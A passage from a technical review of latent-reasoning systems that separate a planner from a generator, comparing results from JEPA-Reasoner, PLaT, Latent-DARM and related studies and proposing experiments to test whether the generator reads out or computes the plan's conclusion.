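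Johansson's main explanation for the drop is that the decoder trained only on the encoder's vectors, so the planner's output was unfamiliar to it. Off-distribution noise causes the same problem, but here the unfamiliar input came from the system's own planner. Another, simpler cause may be that some information about the problem never reached the decoder. The decoder reads the last vector in the sequence, but only the first starts as the encoded problem, and the others start as small random numbers. The sequences for different puzzles also ended up close together, which would make it hard for the decoder to tell the puzzles apart.

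The other two tasks, finding shortest paths and evaluating arithmetic expressions, don't help. Every version of the system scored near zero on both.

The paper also describes six sets of ablations, which vary the system's components, the length of the sequence, the planner's settings, the starting vectors, the decoder's training inputs and a penalty for moving far from the encoded problem. Johansson wrote the code for them but left the full results to a later version. Johansson predicts, but has not yet shown, that switching off planning will restore the 95% and that training the decoder on the planner's output will repair the drop.

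Bypassing the Reasoner in JEPA-Reasoner would require a new Talker, because the existing one learned to reconstruct text from vectors and would probably just write out the encoded question. Researchers could train a second Talker of the same size to answer from encoded questions. If it solved nearly as many GSM8K problems as the original pair, the Reasoner's planning would add little that a Talker couldn't learn to do itself.

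### Stopping the planner early

If the planner does the reasoning, the answers should improve as it takes more steps. The earlier experiments on Coconut and CODI showed some sign of this in single models, which often solved more GSM8K problems with each additional latent step.

Johansson decoded answers during planning, but the paper gives two accounts of the result. In one, accuracy on the logic task is highest at the first step and then falls. In the other, it stays constant over 200 steps while the energy goes down. The accounts may describe different measurements, because the paper uses "step" both for a position in the sequence and for a round of adjustment. Under either account, more planning didn't improve the answers. The energy, which is the planner's own measure of progress, still fell, so such a measure can be a poor guide to whether a planner is solving the problem.

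In PLaT, researchers could give the Decoder an early vector and the words that introduce the final answer, then let it continue. A correct answer to the apple problem from the first vector would be ambiguous, because the Planner might already have finished the sum. Longer problems would be more informative. A Planner that works through one operation at a time should need more vectors for five operations than for two, whereas the vectors from a Planner that copies the question should be equally useful at any point.

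### Changing only the conclusion

Someone has to find the conclusion in the plan before they can edit it. Liu and Chen's tree-search experiment comes closest to this in a decoupled model, because they measured what the route vectors contain.

At each branch, the route can go to one of two sibling nodes. Each node has its own vocabulary vector, and any two such vectors define a plane. Liu and Chen projected the plan vector onto the plane for the two siblings and wrote the result as a mixture:

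projection = α·l₀ + β·l₁

Here l₀ and l₁ are the siblings' vectors, and α and β are their weights. The node on the correct route had the larger weight 99.89% of the time. This is the best direct evidence that a decoupled model's plan contains a conclusion.

The calculation starts with the correct pair of siblings, though, which a Talker would have to identify for itself. Liu and Chen also ranked the planes for all pairs of vocabulary vectors by their distance from the plan vector. On average, the siblings' plane ranked among the closest 1.72%. With a vocabulary of 30 tokens, and therefore 435 pairs, that would be about seventh or eighth place.

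A stricter check would ignore the siblings and pick the vocabulary vector nearest to each plan vector. This lookup can't reason about a tree, so if it recovered nearly as many routes as the Talker, there would be little doubt that the plan explicitly encodes the route.

The weights show what the plan contains, but not what the Talker uses. To test what it uses, researchers could swap α and β in one vector, so that the wrong sibling becomes the stronger one, and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. A Talker that only reads out should then write the wrong node. If it still wrote the right one, it would have to be using something else, perhaps the neighboring vectors. The edited vector would still be a mixture of the same two nodes, so it should be more familiar to the Talker than noise. The wrong sibling is already stronger in about one vector in 900, so researchers could also check what the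 Talker writes in those cases without editing anything.

Maths plans are harder to edit because nobody has shown where a PLaT or JEPA-Reasoner plan would hold the 10. In written drafts, where the conclusion is easy to find, models often rejected an altered conclusion. When the plan consists of vectors, failing to find the 10 could mean that the planner never computed it or that the researchers used the wrong search method.

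### Readers that cannot solve the problem

If a reader that is too simple to solve a problem can get the answer from the plan, the plan must contain the answer in an accessible form. But it is hard to be sure that the reader is too simple to solve the problem on its own.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, faced this problem with a single language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that moves through a grid of walls towards a goal. To test whether the model's internal vectors encode its upcoming moves, they trained a small decoder to predict ten moves from three of those vectors. But the vectors might encode only the positions of the agent and the goal, and the decoder might then work out the route, as in the case of the copying planner.

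The experiment included two precautions against the decoder doing the navigation itself. The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't choose a first move and then continue from it. The experiment also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, on the reasoning that larger ones should do better if the decoder were navigating.

With vectors from the end of the model's reasoning, the one-layer decoder got the first move right 50.6% of the time and the two-layer decoder 66.5%. Four layers were not consistently better than two. Getting all of the first five moves right was much harder. With vectors from before the reasoning, the two-layer decoder did so 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the vectors themselves contain information about the plan.

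The precautions help, but the decoder could still be doing some of the planning. The same study recovered rough positions for the agent and the goal from the model's vectors. In an open grid, knowing that the goal is up and to the right is almost enough to predict several moves, and a decoder can do that for each move separately. The gain from one layer to two is also what we would expect if the decoder were computing something. The four-layer version may have failed to improve because it had only 3,000 trajectories to learn from. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since routes often repeat the same move.

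The Mono-Talker's single pass is a similar restriction, but its 198 million parameters still leave room to calculate before the words come out.

Researchers can also check a probe with a control task, in which they train the same probe to predict labels that the vectors have no reason to encode, such as random ones assigned to each word. If the probe learns those labels about as well as the real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the vectors encode. This check would be useful for the grid maps that Arghal and colleagues studied. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe identified 39.1% of cells and a larger network identified 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues take the difference to mean that the model encodes the map in a non-linear way, but a control task would show how much of it comes from the larger probe's own ability to learn labels.

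For the apple problem, the control could be a different calculation, such as 3 × 4 + 2, which the planner does not need to find how many apples are left. Researchers could train two identical readers on the same plans, one to answer 10 and the other to answer 14. If both learned equally well, they are probably calculating their answers from 3, 4 and 2. If the first did much better, the plan probably contains the 10.

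PLaT also limits the generator in another way, in an experiment meant to choose a segment length. Wang and colleagues trained versions in which the Decoder writes at most two tokens from each vector instead of eight. Accuracy on the first attempt fell from 36.20% to 13.98% on GSM8K, and from 84.63% to 27.50% on MultiArith. A Decoder that needs to write "12 − 2 =" before it can produce "10" would lose accuracy under this limit. But the Planner in the two-token version must also produce about four times as many vectors for the same solution, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. A cleaner test would keep the eight-token Planner and make its Decoder give each result without writing the equation first.

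### One plan and 128 answers

PLaT's Planner always produces the same vectors for a given question, so any variation between attempts comes from randomly sampling the Decoder's words. On GSM8K, the first attempt was right for 36.20% of questions, and at least one of 128 attempts was right for 80.59%. So for about 44% of questions, the right answer appeared only in a later sample from the same plan.

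Sampling settles the answer in these cases. Whether the Decoder is also reasoning depends on where its probabilities come from, and there are several possibilities:

- The plan may represent both 10 and 12 as possible answers. The Decoder then reads out an uncertain plan, and chance picks one of them.
- The plan may contain 3, 4 and 2, and the Decoder may do the arithmetic unreliably. This is independent inference, even when it goes wrong.
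- The plan may say little about the answer, and the Decoder may guess. Answers to school maths problems are often small whole numbers, so 128 guesses will sometimes include the right one.

PLaT's design limits how much reasoning the Decoder can do. The Decoder works only from the current vector, so it could finish "12 − 2 =" with a 10, but it can't carry a result from one written segment to the next. To solve a whole problem, it would have to work from a single vector.

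The size of the gap isn't evidence of reasoning in the Decoder either. An ordinary model that writes out its steps gained about as much over the same number of attempts, rising from 49.96% to 93.18%. CODI, which reasons in vectors but has no separate generator, rose only from 54.55% to 72.37%.

Variation in the text also does not always mean that the plan is undecided. On average, another language model classified 4.35 of the 4.65 different texts sampled at each position as compatible with a reference solution. Some of these texts may be different ways to write the same step. A compatible text can still belong to an attempt that ends with the wrong answer.

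The sampled answers could show more than the two percentages. Drawing 128 answers from another question's plan would measure how often the Decoder finds the right answer by chance. If the right answer to the original question was usually the Decoder's second choice, the plan had probably narrowed the options. If the wrong answers to the apple problem were mostly numbers like 11 or 9, close to the correct result, that would suggest the Decoder was doing the subtraction unreliably rather than reading out an answer from the plan.

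### Exchanging the planner or the generator

Another approach is to replace a whole module and check whether the result improves. In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) did this with complete language models, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and the left-to-right model Llama-3.2-3B. One model, the planner, writes hints, and the other, the executor, uses them to answer the question. The instructions forbid the planner to state the answer, so the executor is supposed to do some reasoning.

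The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the easiest and hardest of five sets of maths problems.

| Planner | Executor | DART-1 (easiest) | DART-5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 47.5 | 30.0 |
| LLaDA | Llama | 53.5 | 27.0 |
| Llama | LLaDA | 73.0 | 25.0 |
| LLaDA | LLaDA | 68.5 | 17.0 |

On the easiest problems, replacing Llama with LLaDA as the executor raised the score by 15.0 or 25.5 points, depending on the planner. Replacing Llama with LLaDA as the planner raised the score by 6.0 points with one executor and lowered it by 4.5 with the other. Without a planner, LLaDA scored 80.0% and Llama 44.5%, so the pairs' scores mostly followed the executor's own ability. On the hardest problems, Llama scored higher alone (36.5% against 15.0%), and the pairs did better with Llama as the executor. Each test seems to have used about 200 questions, so the smaller differences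 could be chance, but the larger ones are good evidence that these executors do a lot of the reasoning.

Replacing the generator can help show whether it reasons or only reads out the plan. If the generator does the arithmetic, one that is better at arithmetic should improve the results a great deal. If it only reads out the plan, the replacement should make little difference, as long as both generators can read the plan.

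Berrayana and colleagues used the exchanges to classify the questions that the LLaDA planner and Llama executor got wrong. When a Llama planner fixed the error, they counted it as a planning failure, and when a LLaDA executor fixed it, they counted it as an execution failure. They report that planning caused most of the failures when the models communicated in text. But their table shows more execution than planning failures on four of the five sets of maths problems. On DART-1, for example, the shares are 43.6% for execution and 41.5% for planning.

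Some of the shares also add up to more than 100%, as on ARC-Challenge, where they are 56.5% for planning and 54.6% for execution. Some errors count twice because either exchange can fix them. On DART-5, the two shares add up to less than 16%, which leaves most of the errors unexplained. An exchange can show that a different module would have avoided an error, but not that the original module was the only cause. It also doesn't show whether an executor that failed had misread a good plan or reasoned badly from it.

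### When the planner sends vectors

*Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on a version in which LLaDA sends its vectors to Llama through a projector, a small trained network. Llama still receives the question. The table compares this pair with each model alone and with the pair that communicates in text.

| System | DART-1 | DART-3 | DART-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA alone | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
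| Llama alone | 44.5 | 28.0 | 36.5 |
| LLaDA to Llama, text | 53.5 | 35.5 | 27.0 |
| LLaDA to Llama, vectors for 64 tokens | 78.5 | 57.0 | 54.0 |

On the hardest problems, the LLaDA and Llama pair that used vectors was right 54% of the time. Llama would have been right only about 15% of the time if it had just repeated LLaDA's answers, so repetition doesn't explain that score. On the easiest problems, the pair scored about as well as LLaDA alone, which is what we would expect if Llama read LLaDA's answers out of the vectors.

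Llama might have reasoned from the plan, but training also gave it an advantage. The projector was trained on 35,000 questions with answers, including 5,000 from each of the five DART sets. The paper describes both language models as unchanged, but its training details include LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to Llama. Llama had no such training when tested alone. The scores also vary oddly with plan length. On DART-5, the pair scored 54.0% with 64 tokens, 36.0% with 128 and 52.5% with 256. The 128-token score is slightly lower than Llama's score without a plan. Training the same projector and adapters on plans from the wrong questions would show how much of the gain comes from the planner.

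Berrayana and colleagues repeated the failure analysis for this pair. On DART-1, the planner's share of failures fell from 41.5% to 30.2% and the executor's rose to 70.0%. They conclude that vectors communicate the plan better than text. But the planner's share rose on six of the nine benchmarks, including DART-5, where it went from 10.1% to 21.2%. The replacement pairs also communicated in text, so each replacement changed both the model and the type of message.

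Exchanging modules would be even harder with a Talker. It would probably fail with vectors from an unfamiliar planner, just as the receiver that Zhu and colleagues tested failed with a new sender. Researchers would have to train a new connection for each pair of planner and Talker, and that training could teach the system to solve problems.

### What a generator can do and what it normally does

Llama can answer 44.5% of the easiest DART questions on its own, but this doesn't show that it works those answers out when it has a plan. It might solve a problem only when the plan is missing or unclear. For the same reason, a generator that still writes 10 after researchers delete its plan may normally read the 10 from the plan.

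This is a form of compensation, in which the remaining parts of a network take over work from a removed part. It can make an important part look useless. In the experiments on latent reasoning, for example, after researchers removed one step, a later step could take the numbers from the question again.

The grid study may include another case. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's vectors with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing vectors in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the vectors in every layer at once, and only at certain positions. The other layers may have preserved or recomputed the original information, or the single-layer vectors may not have affected the choice of move, even though a probe could read them. The researchers describe these experiments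 as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

Editing the plan's conclusion is less open to this problem than deleting the plan, because the generator still has a conclusion to read. If the conclusion is changed from 10 to 12, a generator that normally reads the plan should write 12, even if it could work out 10 by itself. If it writes 10, it must be using something besides the stated conclusion. The edit has to be small, because the generator might otherwise be responding to a conflict that never occurs in normal use.

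The opposite mistake is to assume that a generator lacks ability because it fails without the plan. Interlat's LLaMA actor did much worse without a message than a model that had never learned to expect one. Johansson's decoder had the reverse problem, because it had trained only without plans. Training it both with and without them would have made the comparison between planning and no planning fairer.

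If a retrained generator can answer from encoded questions, researchers would still have to edit the ordinary plans given to the original generator to find out whether it does the same. A failure would be more informative, because if a generator of the same size couldn't learn to solve the problems from encoded questions, even with plenty of training, the original was probably not solving them either.
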